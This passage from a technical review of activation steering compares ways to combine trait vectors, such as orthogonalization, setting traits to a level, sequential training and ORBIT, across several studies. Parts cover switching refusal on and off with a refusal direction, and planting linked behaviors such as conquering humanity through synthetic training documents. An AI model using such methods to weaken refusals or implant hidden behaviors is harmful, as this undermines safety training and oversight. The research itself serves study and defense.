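For more traits, the coordinates are $z = (U^{\top}U)^{-1}U^{\top}h$, where the columns of $U$ are the trait directions. To steer, Ogasawara and colleagues compute the coordinates, change the ones they want, and rebuild the activation with $r$ unchanged. The inverse exists only if no direction is an exact linear combination of the others.

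They describe this as orthogonalization because each trait gets its own perpendicular axis in the space of coordinates. In the model's own activation space, the directions still overlap as much as before. This matters for plain addition. Adding $\alpha$ to the sycophancy coordinate and rebuilding the activation gives

$$(z_a + \alpha)\,a + z_b\,b + r = h + \alpha a$$

which is ordinary steering with the original vector. Coordinates alone therefore can't reduce the interference that plain addition causes.

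Coordinates also become unreliable when directions nearly coincide. The highest cosine that Ogasawara and colleagues tested was 0.87. At that cosine, increasing the projection onto one trait by 1 while holding the other projection fixed changes the first trait's coordinate by 4.1 and the other's by −3.6. Small errors in the extracted directions can also produce large errors in the coordinates.

### Setting a trait to a level

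Coordinates are useful when a researcher wants to set a trait to a chosen level instead of pushing it by a fixed amount, because the level after a push still depends on where the activation started. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) showed this for refusal in Llama 3 8B in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*. Adding the refusal direction with a coefficient of 1 made the model refuse a harmless request, but it also refused a harmful request when the coefficient was 0, so the coefficient alone did not determine whether it refused.

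Their solution replaces the activation's projection with a chosen one. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations with and without the behavior, $v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, and $u$ is $v$ scaled to length one, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + (u \cdot \mu_-)\,u + \alpha v$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the projection matches the average without refusal, and the model answered both example requests. With $\alpha = 1$, the projection matches the average with refusal, and the model refused both. Control was better than with plain addition but still imperfect, and values slightly below 0 and above 1 worked best.

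The term with $\mu_-$ matters because a projection of zero doesn't always mean a behavior is absent. In one of the ten models that Marshall and colleagues tested, setting the projection to zero produced nonsense, while setting it to its average without refusal produced coherent text.

Ogasawara and colleagues call their version parameterized steering. It uses the formula

$$h' = h + \big(u \cdot (t - h)\big)\,u, \qquad t = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\mu_+ + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\mu_-$$

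This is the same operation on a different scale, where −1 now means the average without the trait and 1 means the average with it. Suppose those averages project to 2 and 10, and two prompts start at 3 and 8. Adding the full difference of 8 moves the prompts to 11 and 16, whereas setting the trait to 1 moves both to 10, and setting it again has no further effect.

### Why the order matters, and how coordinates help

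Setting the projection to a chosen value works well for one trait, but when traits overlap, each new setting changes the projection set before it. Suppose again that the sycophancy and humor directions have a cosine of 0.6, and that an activation has a projection of zero onto both. A researcher wants a projection of −10 for sycophancy and 10 for humor.

If they set sycophancy first, its projection falls to −10 and humor's falls to −6. Raising humor from −6 to 10 then takes a push of 16 along the humor direction, which raises sycophancy by 9.6. Sycophancy ends at −0.4, almost where it started. If they set humor first, sycophancy reaches its target of −10, but humor ends at 0.4.

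With coordinates, the researcher sets $z_a$ to −10 and $z_b$ to 10. Changing one coordinate does not change the other, so setting them in either order gives the same activation, $-10a + 10b$. Ogasawara and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of traits as long as the directions are linearly independent.

The projections still interact. In this example they end at −4 for sycophancy and 4 for humor, because the change along each direction cancels part of the change along the other. Reaching the original targets for both projections would require coordinates of −25 and 25, which makes the change to the activation two and a half times as large. Coordinates remove the dependence on order by changing what "level" means, and researchers have to test whether the new meaning fits the model's behavior. To choose sensible targets, Ogasawara and colleagues shift and scale each coordinate so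 that −1 is its average without the trait and 1 is its average with the trait.

### Results for overlapping traits

Most of the experiments use Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, and multiple-choice questions with two answers. The traits are power-seeking, wealth-seeking, corrigibility, myopia and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. The score is the difference between the logits of the answer that matches the trait and the one that doesn't. Logits are the model's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities.

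Ogasawara and colleagues also rescale each trait's steering coefficients so that −1 and 1 mark the ends of the range where the trait's score rises steadily. For power-seeking, the score was almost flat below about −0.6 and fell above 0.5 on the original scale, so those values became the new −1 and 1.

To measure sensitivity, they held one trait's coefficient fixed, varied the other's from −2 to 2, and took the standard deviation of the fixed trait's score. They then averaged these standard deviations over fixed coefficients from −2 to 2. Across the highly correlated pairs, with cosines from 0.62 to 0.87, average sensitivity was 1.508 for plain addition and 0.827 for setting with coordinates.

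Most of that improvement seems to come from setting rather than from coordinates. Without coordinates, sensitivity was 0.975 for the trait set first and 0.355 for the trait set last. Their average, 0.665, is lower than 0.827. Using coordinates spreads the interference more evenly between the two traits but doesn't reduce it overall on this measure.

Wealth-seeking and myopia, which barely overlap, provide similar evidence. Their cosine is only 0.028, yet the sensitivity of wealth-seeking to myopia still fell from 0.571 to 0.223. Part of this drop may come from the scale of the coefficients. Before the range adjustment, raising a coefficient by 1 adds the full trait vector under plain addition but only half of it under setting, so the same sweep covers half the distance under setting. The adjustment changes these distances for each trait, so the size of the effect is hard to estimate.

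A second measure, less open to this objection, is the range of a trait's scores as its coefficient goes from −1 to 1 while the other trait stays fixed. A larger range is better. The table shows averages for highly correlated pairs. For the written answers, GPT-5-mini rated each trait from 0 to 10, so those ranges are on a different scale.

| Test | Other trait fixed at | Plain addition | Setting | Setting with coordinates |
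|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, multiple choice | −1 | 1.55 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Llama 2, multiple choice | 1 | 1.79 | 3.04 | 3.51 |
| Llama 2, written answers | −1 | 1.95 | 0.09 | 2.24 |
| Llama 2, written answers | 1 | 2.79 | 0.16 | 3.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | −1 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | 1 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

On multiple-choice questions in Llama 2, setting with coordinates had roughly twice the range of plain addition. In written answers, its advantage shrank to 15 to 18 per cent. Setting without coordinates worked well on multiple choice but barely changed the written answers. The paper calls the two sets of results "roughly similar" and doesn't explain why setting without coordinates worked so much less well in written answers. If this drop is real, it is the best evidence that coordinates help.

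Results on the newer Qwen3-8B were mixed. Setting with coordinates gave a larger range than plain addition when the other trait was at −1 and a smaller range when it was at 1. In the worst case, with power-seeking at 1, the range for willingness to coordinate was 1.08 under plain addition but 0.02 under setting with coordinates.

Ogasawara and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B toward less biased, less toxic and more truthful answers. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the desired answer.

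| Method | Less biased | Less toxic | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.5 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| Plain addition, original range | 48.0 | 47.0 | 43.5 |
| Plain addition, adjusted range | 59.0 | 81.0 | 54.0 |
| Setting | 72.0 | 96.0 | 84.0 |
| Setting with coordinates | 69.5 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

Here, using coordinates made setting slightly worse on all three benchmarks. Adjusting the strength of plain addition recovered up to 34 points, far more than using coordinates gained or lost. The paper compares these results with published ones for MAT-Steer, a method that learns when to apply each vector. But the unsteered scores in the two studies differ by up to 41 points, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

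### Warmth without sycophancy

A model that counsels people should be warm toward them without agreeing with everything they say. Ogasawara and colleagues tried to produce this combination in Llama 2 by steering away from sycophancy and toward warmth. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
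| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Away from sycophancy only | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Toward warmth only | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, "orthogonal" addition | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, setting with coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Steering away from sycophancy more than halved warmth, and adding the warmth vector recovered only 3.5 points. Setting the coordinates instead raised warmth to 43.0 without increasing sycophancy. This was a clear gain over plain addition, but the model was still much less warm than without steering.

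The "orthogonal" addition did nearly as well, which is puzzling because adding to a coordinate is identical to plain addition. The paper gives no separate formula for this variant. One appendix describes only "an additive update" to a coordinate, and another mentions "removing the sycophancy trait from warmth", which sounds like subtracting a projection. But if the two directions have a positive cosine, that subtraction should reduce the warmth reading further. Removing warmth from the sycophancy vector should raise the warmth reading but reduce sycophancy less, and sycophancy did not change. The variant may also have used a different steering strength. Until its exact operation is known, the 12-point gain is weak evidence for orthogonalization.

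The examples used to compute the vectors may be a bigger obstacle to separating the traits than the vectors' geometry. When Ogasawara and colleagues plotted the activations of their examples, the region for warm but not sycophantic responses was almost empty, even after the change of coordinates. They suggest that some examples show both traits despite being designed to show only one.

The warmth examples were built to avoid this. Language models wrote five versions of each of 1,000 answers, from very cold to very warm, keeping the substance the same. GPT-6 Astra checked the 503 cases where the answer was supposed to contradict the user's belief and found that none of the responses endorsed it. If those warm answers still look sycophantic in activation space, the sycophancy direction may capture something broader than agreeing with false claims. The warmth direction is also mixed with length,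 since the very warm answer was longer than the very cold one in 79.5 per cent of cases.

A researcher can use coordinates to request any combination of trait levels, including one the examples hardly cover. The algebra doesn't ensure that the model will respond to the resulting activation with a warm and honest answer. Ogasawara and colleagues expect further improvement to come from more carefully built datasets or models with cleaner internal representations.

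## Why perpendicular directions can still produce coupled behavior

Orthogonalization guarantees that steering along one direction leaves the projection onto the other unchanged at the steered layer, but not that the two traits will vary independently in the text the model then writes. Researchers who have checked the text have mostly found that the traits still change together.

### The Big Five after orthogonalization

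Bhandari and colleagues ran the fullest test of this, using the six versions of the Big Five directions described above, which ranged from the originals to a fully perpendicular set. They built the directions for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-8B from texts that showed a high or low level of each trait. With each version, they steered the models toward and away from each trait at equal strength and asked them interview questions based on a Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4o-mini then rated each trait in the answers from 1 to 5.

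The table compares the original directions with the Löwdin directions, which are perpendicular. Each number is the average rating when steering toward the trait minus the average when steering away from it, so the largest possible value is 4. The letters show which trait had the largest side effect: openness (O), conscientiousness (C), extraversion (E), agreeableness (A) or neuroticism (N).

| Model | Steered trait | Target, original | Largest side effect, original | Target, Löwdin | Largest side effect, Löwdin |
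|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (N) | 2.9 | −3.0 (N) |
| Llama | Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (N) | 2.9 | 2.6 (A) |
| Llama | Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (N) | 3.0 | −2.5 (N) |
| Llama | Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (C) | 3.7 | −3.1 (N) |
| Llama | Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (A) | 3.2 | −3.1 (A) |
| Mistral | Openness | 3.3 | 3.3 (A) | 3.1 | 2.8 (A) |
| Mistral | Conscientiousness | 2.2 | −2.0 (N) | 2.4 | 2.0 (A) |
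| Mistral | Extraversion | 3.1 | 3.3 (A) | 3.3 | 3.0 (A) |
| Mistral | Agreeableness | 2.7 | −3.3 (N) | 2.8 | −2.3 (N) |
| Mistral | Neuroticism | 0.7 | −1.2 (E) | −0.1 | −1.1 (E) |

In Llama, steering openness changed neuroticism more than it changed openness, both before and after orthogonalization. Across all ten rows, the largest side effect shrank by about a tenth on average, from 2.85 to 2.55 points, while the average target effect stayed at about 2.7. Removing the overlap therefore helped, but far less than it would have if the overlap had been the main cause.

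Bhandari and colleagues also give full results for every version except the original. The next table averages their absolute values. It leaves out neuroticism steering in Mistral, which barely worked.

| Version | Perpendicular? | Llama: target | Llama: other traits | Mistral: target | Mistral: other traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Löwdin | Yes | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Gram-Schmidt | Yes | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
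| Full subtraction above threshold | No | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Half subtraction above threshold | No | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Löwdin | Yes | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

Two perpendicular sets of directions built from the same originals can have quite different side effects. Gram-Schmidt had the smallest side effects in both models, although Bhandari and colleagues consider it the most damaging version. In Llama, two of its directions shifted their traits the wrong way, probably because of the sign error suggested earlier, and steering openness or neuroticism still changed at least one other trait about as much as the target. Steering agreeableness was more selective, changing it by 2.67 points and no other trait by more than 1.89. The Löwdin direction changed agreeableness by 3.67 points and neuroticism by 3.11.

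Each average probably comes from only eight to ten answers. Nearly all the averages are multiples of a tenth, a ninth or an eighth, depending on the steered trait, which matches the number of questions per trait in the standard 44-item questionnaire. The soft and full Löwdin versions seem to use the same directions, which makes them an accidental repeat of the experiment, and their individual results differ by up to 0.33 points.

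### Side effects that come from the judge

The same pattern of fractions suggests that the judge rated all five traits using only answers to questions about the steered trait. An enthusiastic answer to a question about curiosity could easily also look extraverted, agreeable and emotionally stable. Steering openness with the Löwdin direction in Llama had this effect, raising conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness by 1.9 to 3.0 points and lowering neuroticism by 3.0.

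Bhandari and colleagues interpret such results as movement along a "broader social axis" in the model. The axis can't be a simple scale from good to bad, because steering conscientiousness in Llama lowered extraversion by 1.1 points. But it could also be in the judge's ratings. They used a single judge and no human raters, so it is unclear how much of the coupling comes from the model. Giving the judge human-written answers that differ in only one trait would help settle this.

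When a model fills in a questionnaire about itself, steering that merely makes it agree more often could change several trait scores at once. Even before steering, a model may lean toward agreeing. *Personality in weight space*, an undated web page, reports that an unmodified Qwen3.5-4B gave an average rating of 4.64 to 28 statements worded toward a trait and 2.88 to 16 worded away from one. A model that answered consistently would have rated the second group at around 1.4.

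### The apparent cost in fluency

Bhandari and colleagues also report that orthogonalization made the text less fluent. When they steered toward openness, the average fluency rating fell from 5.0 with the original directions to about 4.4 with the Löwdin directions. When they steered away from openness, it fell from 3.8 to 2.8. Extraversion had the largest drop, from 4.9 to 3.8 when they steered toward it. They conclude that orthogonalization removes shared components that fluent writing depends on.

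The evidence that removing shared components caused the loss of fluency is weak. The ratings for the original directions come from an earlier paper by Bhandari and colleagues, so some of the drop may come from differences between the two studies. For openness, fluency was also about the same with the Löwdin directions as with the two thresholded versions, which change only the pairs that overlap most. If removing shared components caused the loss, those milder versions should have lost less fluency.

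The workshop paper *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* also found that removing all the overlap between its directions with Gram-Schmidt produced "negligible behavioral change". For its Big Five directions, this may be because there was little overlap to remove. If every pair had a cosine of 0.09, which is one reading of the paper's effective rank, Gram-Schmidt would rotate no direction by more than about 9 degrees. The paper's ad hoc traits overlapped more, so their results would be more informative, but the abstract doesn't give separate behavioral results for them.

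### A coupling built from documents

In October 2026, Hahm and colleagues reported a test that largely avoids confusion between related traits. They invented three characters, each with two behaviors that have no obvious connection. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is fascinated by quantum computing and wants to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science like a rubber duck and talks people out of their human friendships.

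For each character, a Gemini model wrote 1,000 documents describing both behaviors, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. Hahm and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. The model still showed almost no sign of either behavior when asked relevant questions.

They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples of the first behavior only. The second behavior appeared in 49 to 93 per cent of answers, depending on the character. Without the documents, the same fine-tuning never produced it. Fine-tuning on a similar behavior, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum computing, produced the second behavior in at most 10 per cent of answers. The coupling was therefore specific to the behaviors that the documents linked.

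To test steering, they used the models trained only on the documents and extracted a direction for each behavior with the persona-vector method. They added the first behavior's direction to one layer at a time, with a range of coefficients, and asked questions about the second behavior. For example, they steered the model toward owls and asked about its favorite tree. They then subtracted the steering vector's projection onto the second behavior's direction, which made the two perpendicular, and repeated the test. The table shows the highest rate of the second behavior at any layer and coefficient.

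| Character | Second behavior | No steering | Original vector | Second direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Preference for acacia trees | 0% | 60% | 70% |
| Quanquer | Conquering humanity | 0% | 90% | 80% |
| Ducky | Discouraging friendships | 0% | 70% | 60% |

The corrected vectors still produced the first behavior in up to 100 per cent of answers. Steering a model that had not been trained on the documents did not produce the second behavior at any layer or coefficient tested. The coupling therefore came from training on the documents, and removing the overlap at the steered layer did not prevent it.

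The percentages are rough because each comes from ten answers, so a difference of 10 points is a single answer. They also come from the best layer and coefficient, so they overstate the typical rates. We can't tell from the highest rates whether the correction weakened the coupling at other layers, and the paper notes that the most effective settings shifted. If the two directions barely overlapped before the correction, it would have changed the steering vector very little.

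The judge is unlikely to have produced this pattern by confusing acacias with owls, since the two are easy to tell apart. Hahm and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 re-score the answers from the fine-tuning experiment, and both sets of scores showed the same pattern.

The documents present each link as an established fact, and in some cases almost as a rule. For instance, Acaciawl's documents were meant to state that anyone whose favorite animal isn't an owl has no particular preference for trees. Ordinary text links traits much more loosely, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether realistic pretraining creates similarly strong couplings.

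### Warmth and sycophancy without a vector

Warmth and sycophancy are a more natural example. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, without steering vectors. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 responses from real conversations more warmly without changing their meaning or factual accuracy.

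The fine-tuned models then answered questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'. Without a stated belief, it was about 7 points higher, so roughly 4 of the 11 points are specific to agreeing with the user. The gap was 12.1 points when users expressed both a false belief and an emotion.

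Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates changed by −13 to +3 points, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the result. Using system prompts to make models warmer had an effect similar to warm fine-tuning, but weaker and less consistent. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, which is evidence against a general weakening of safety training.

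The coupling here can't be an artifact of how researchers extract vectors, because nobody extracted or added a direction. It could still involve overlapping directions inside the model, because fine-tuning changes the activations too. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the coupling may come from human conversations, where warmth and honesty often conflict, or from the people who rate model answers during training, who may reward warmth over correctness. Either would teach the model that warm speakers tend to agree, and making two extracted vectors perpendicular would not remove that association.

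### Later layers respond to more than the extracted direction

An extracted direction describes how the activations differ when a model shows a trait. It need not be the direction to which the model's behavior is most sensitive. Let $g$ be the direction of greatest sensitivity for trait $b$, scaled so that a small push $c$ along a direction $a$ changes the trait score by about

$$c\,(a \cdot g)$$

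The later layers determine $g$. Suppose the extracted directions $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$ are perpendicular, but $g = (0.6, 0.8)$. A push of 1 along $a$ then raises the score for $b$ by 0.6, even though the projection onto $b$ at the steered layer doesn't change.

The side effect would occur even if every later layer were linear. Because they are nonlinear, $g$ also varies with the prompt and with how far steering has already moved the activation, so no fixed correction to $a$ can cancel the side effect everywhere. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such an interaction between two perpendicular refusal directions, where removing either one changed how strongly the model represented the other.

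Projections onto perpendicular directions can also depend on each other without steering. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves this with points spread evenly over a sphere. If a point lies almost entirely along one direction, its projection onto every perpendicular direction must be close to zero, so the first projection gives information about the others.

Later layers mix directions, but that doesn't explain why only some traits become coupled. The experiments with invented characters suggest that the model learns which behaviors go together. Steering toward an interest in quantum computing makes the activations resemble those for text by or about Quanquer, and the later layers then also favor words that fit his other goals. System prompts that mentioned only the first behavior also produced the second in 45 to 56 per cent of answers on average.

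The links can also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents that linked discouraging friendships to recommending whisky as a present for classmates. After fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64 per cent of answers, although no document described that style and recommending whisky together. A researcher who removed only the direction for discouraging friendships might miss another behavior linked to it.

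The couplings don't always work both ways. Fine-tuning on the preference for acacias made the model prefer owls in every answer, but fine-tuning on discouraging friendships never produced the rubber-duck style. The cosine between two trait directions is the same whichever trait comes first, so it can't explain this difference by itself. However, the training examples about friendships were plainly written, which may have suppressed the rubber-duck style.

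*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that trait directions vary with the persona. If steering changes which character the model is playing, a sycophancy direction extracted from the default assistant may no longer be the right one to remove.

### Several directions for the same behavior

A trait may also have more than one direction that produces it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show why behavior alone can't identify a unique one. For small pushes, steering with a vector $v$ changes the model's logits by about $\alpha J v$, where $J$ is a matrix that describes how sensitive each logit is to each number in the activation. If some vector $n$ has no effect on the logits, so that $Jn = 0$, then

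$$J(v + n) = Jv$$

and steering with $v + n$ has the same effect as steering with $v$.

Under this approximation, two perpendicular vectors can have exactly the same side effects as two overlapping ones. Suppose $a$ and $b$ have length one and a cosine of 0.6, and $n$ is a vector of length one that is perpendicular to both and has no effect on the logits. Define

$$a' = a + 0.775\,n, \qquad b' = b - 0.775\,n$$

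Their dot product is $0.6 - 0.775^2$, which is zero apart from rounding, so $a'$ and $b'$ are perpendicular. But each changes the logits exactly as its original does, so knowing that two vectors are perpendicular is not enough to predict their side effects. This example doesn't model orthogonalization procedures, which don't add vectors like $n$.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They added random perpendicular vectors of length one to steering vectors for traits such as formality and politeness, and the trait scores hardly changed. But the steering vectors apparently kept their extracted lengths, so the added vectors may have been tiny by comparison. When they matched the lengths in Qwen2.5-3B, the added vector changed the logits about as much as the steering vector did.

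Adding a perpendicular vector also changed the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. In Qwen, the change was 27 to 33 per cent smaller. Geometry alone would give a reduction of about 29 per cent, because the difference between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as either.

A separate test compared steering vectors from two extraction methods. Their cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet steering with either method's vectors produced texts with similar trait scores. This could mean that both worked equally well or that neither had much effect, because the reported effect sizes compare the two sets of steered texts only with each other. The pretraining study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues provides stronger evidence, since early directions still steered the finished model despite their low cosine with the final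 ones.

If several directions can produce a trait, removing one of them may leave the others in the steering vector. Training against the behavior itself avoids this problem. Hahm and colleagues trained their models not to give answers showing the second behavior, after which fine-tuning on the first behavior no longer produced the second. But this method requires knowing in advance which behavior to suppress. They also did not repeat the steering test after this training.

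### Why removing the overlap sometimes helps

*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) contrasts the findings of Bhandari and colleagues with reports that nearly perpendicular vectors combine well. These results may be compatible. For small pushes and a trait direction $b$ of length one, the side effect of steering along $a$ has two parts:

$$a \cdot g = (a \cdot b)(b \cdot g) + a \cdot g_\perp$$

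$g_\perp$ is the part of $g$ that is perpendicular to $b$. Subtracting the projection of $a$ onto $b$ removes the first term and leaves the second. This helps when most of the side effect comes from the overlap but does little when later layers link the traits in other ways. If the two terms have opposite signs, removing the overlap can make the side effect larger.

The formula also explains why Li and Kasneci protected refusal better with a learned direction than with an extracted one. They chose the learned direction by its effect on refusal, so it was probably closer to $g$. Ogasawara and colleagues' gains are harder to attribute to removing the overlap, because most seemed to come from setting traits to a level.

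The studies also define success differently. *PERSONA* counted "inventive" and "nervous" as combining well because both traits kept their strength, even though the nervousness vector also made the model more careless. Bhandari and colleagues looked for such changes in all the other traits, so they were more likely to find interference.

Steering in the Big Five experiment was also much stronger than in *PERSONA*. Many of the target effects were about 3 points out of a possible 4. This is close to the end of the scale, where a side effect can weaken considerably before the ratings change. Repeating the experiment at several lower strengths, with separate questions for each trait, would show more clearly how much of the coupling comes from the overlap.

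## Methods that change how the directions are applied

Orthogonalization changes the vectors but still adds them to the activation. Other methods change how the directions are learned or replace the addition with a different operation. Nearly every comparison comes from the paper that proposed the method, and most measure only the steered traits. These comparisons can show that a model expresses several chosen traits at once, but they rarely reveal side effects on other traits.

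### Training each direction on steered activations

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* that independently trained steering vectors combine badly because each later vector is applied to activations that the earlier ones have already changed. Their method, Sequential Adaptive Steering, therefore trains each new vector on activations already steered by the earlier ones.

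One method trains a steering direction for each of the Big Five traits in turn, using about 10,000 labeled text samples per trait. For the first trait, a linear classifier learns to distinguish the activations for texts that show a high level of the trait from those for texts that show a low level. The classifier's weights, scaled to length one, become the steering direction. For the second trait, the classifier trains on a mixture of activations recorded without steering and activations recorded with the first direction added at random strengths. Each later classifier also trains on activations shifted by all the directions before it. For each trait, the method uses the layer where the high and low examples separate most cleanly.

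A simplified example shows why the random strengths help. Suppose high-humor and low-humor activations differ on average by $(0.6, 0.8)$ and vary around those averages with a variance of 1 in every direction. The best linear classifier weights the two coordinates by 0.6 and 0.8. Adding a sycophancy vector, $(1, 0)$, to both groups at random strengths with a variance of 9 raises the first coordinate's variance from 1 to 10, so its best weight falls to 0.06. The cosine between the classifier's humor direction and the sycophancy vector drops from 0.6 to about 0.07.

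The result resembles subtracting most of a projection, but the classifier has the advantage of learning to ignore the earlier steering after the intermediate layers have transformed it, whereas orthogonalization uses only the original vector. The procedure still depends on the order of the traits, and adding a new trait at an early layer means retraining every direction after it.

Hoppe and colleagues tested the method by steering Llama-3-8B toward high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. This combination is demanding because Bhandari and colleagues found that steering extraversion in the same model strongly shifted neuroticism in the opposite direction. GPT-4 rated the model's short self-descriptions from 1 to 5. The last column shows perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, so lower is better.

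| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Independent directions | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequential training | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Randomly chosen layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Sequential training moved all three traits much further than independent training did, and damaged the text less. The table probably overstates the gap, because the researchers chose coefficients to keep the rise in perplexity below 50 per cent, but the independent directions far exceeded that limit and might have done better with smaller coefficients. However, sequential training also did better when the two methods were compared at equal perplexity. The choice of layer mattered at least as much, since using random layers removed nearly the whole effect.

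There is little evidence on side effects. Scores for openness and conscientiousness, the two traits that steering should not have changed, appear only in plots without printed numbers. The plots also omit the independent directions, because the text generated with them collapsed. One published example suggests some spillover. When the steered model was asked whether it has few artistic interests, which is a question about openness, its answer described it as "a total diva" and didn't mention art.

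### Rotating the activation instead of adding to it

Unequal lengths and overlaps both distort a plain sum of trait vectors. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured both in Llama-3.2-3B. In a set of character traits, the longest vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7, but only 1.4 times as long at layer 14. Among tone-of-voice directions at layer 14, the cosine was −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic".

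ORBIT replaces the addition of trait directions with a single rotation that preserves the activation's length. It needs up to 150 pairs of contrasting responses per trait but no training. Each trait contributes two axes, the usual average difference $b_k$ (scaled to length one) and the main direction in which individual pairs differ from that average. The axes for all the target traits span a small shared subspace. ORBIT splits each activation $h$ into a part inside this subspace, $h_{\text{in}}$, and a perpendicular part that it leaves unchanged.

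For each token, the method then checks which target traits the activation points away from, and weights them by how far:

$$g_k = \max(0, -\,b_k \cdot h), \qquad t = \frac{\sum_k g_k b_k}{\lVert \sum_k g_k b_k \rVert}$$

A trait that already has a positive projection gets a weight of zero. If all the weights are zero, the activation stays as it is. Otherwise the new activation is

$$h' = (h - h_{\text{in}}) + \lVert h_{\text{in}} \rVert\, t$$

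so the part inside the subspace keeps its length but now points along $t$.

The rotation limits reinforcement, but opposed directions still interfere with each other. If two traits have equal weights and the cosine between their directions is $c$, each ends with a projection of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ times the length of $h_{\text{in}}$. That is 85 per cent for casual and empathetic but only 52 per cent for concise and expert. The weighting can also reverse a trait that is already present. If an activation points toward "expert" but away from "concise", only "concise" gets a weight, and the rotation leaves the expert projection at −45 per cent of the length of $h_{\text{in}}$. Treating a projection of zero as the boundary is also a simplification, as Marshall and colleagues found for refusal.

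Ghasemi and colleagues compared ORBIT with plain addition on two benchmarks, one with five tones and the other with five character traits (deception, evil, humor, empathy and sycophancy). They tested every combination of one, two or three targets from each benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini rated the targets from 0 to 10. The table gives averages over three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Targets | No steering | Plain addition | ORBIT |
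|---|---|---|---|
| One character trait | 1.37 | 2.59 | 3.46 |
| Two character traits | 1.70 | 2.15 | 3.61 |
| Three character traits | 1.86 | 2.13 | 3.59 |
| One tone | 3.92 | 6.14 | 6.43 |
| Two tones | 5.04 | 5.80 | 6.16 |
| Three tones | 5.20 | 5.62 | 5.68 |

For character traits, ORBIT's gain over no steering barely shrank as the number of targets grew, while the gain from plain addition fell from 1.22 points to 0.27. For tones, both methods lost most of their effect, and with three tones plain addition was slightly ahead of ORBIT in two of the three models. The number of targets also seems to have affected the judge, since the unsteered score rose from 3.92 to 5.20 even though each tone appears equally often at every number of targets.

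Much of ORBIT's advantage may come from parts of the method other than the rotation. The main results include an optional boost, which adds a multiple of the trait vectors after rotating and so doesn't preserve length. For pairs of character traits in Qwen2.5-7B, rotation alone scored 2.43, and adding the boost at its normal strength raised the score to 3.51. Plain addition with its coefficient set to zero, which should amount to no steering, scored 2.13, so the rotation supplies only about a fifth of the gain over that baseline. ORBIT also acts at two points in every layer, whereas plain addition acted at a single layer. Ghasemi and colleagues think this sustained intervention explains ORBIT's success with traits such as evil and deception.

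ORBIT was also compared with four simpler ways of combining a separate rotation for each trait. When the targets were empathy and sycophancy, the sycophancy score was 1.94 without steering, at most 2.00 with the simpler methods, and 3.44 with ORBIT. This supports using one shared subspace, provided that ORBIT ran without its boost in that test. For concise and expert, the pair with opposed directions, ORBIT raised the average score only from 6.63 to 7.03, and the best of the simpler methods reached 6.91.

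A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranked the methods in the same order for two and three character traits in Qwen. The paper gives two figures for how often targets improved with pairs of character traits in Llama-3.2-3B, 57 per cent in the text and 81 per cent in a table, but ORBIT leads either way.

The judge rated only the traits that each run targeted, so it would have missed a rise in sycophancy in a run that steered humor and empathy. One test steered two tones in opposite directions, raising "casual" from 1.50 to 8.19 and lowering "expert" from 7.31 to 1.41, while coherence fell from 95 to 84. Casual and expert tones already tend to exclude each other, so raising one while lowering the other is easier than increasing warmth without sycophancy, which the researchers did not test.

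### Learned gates and nonlinear classifiers

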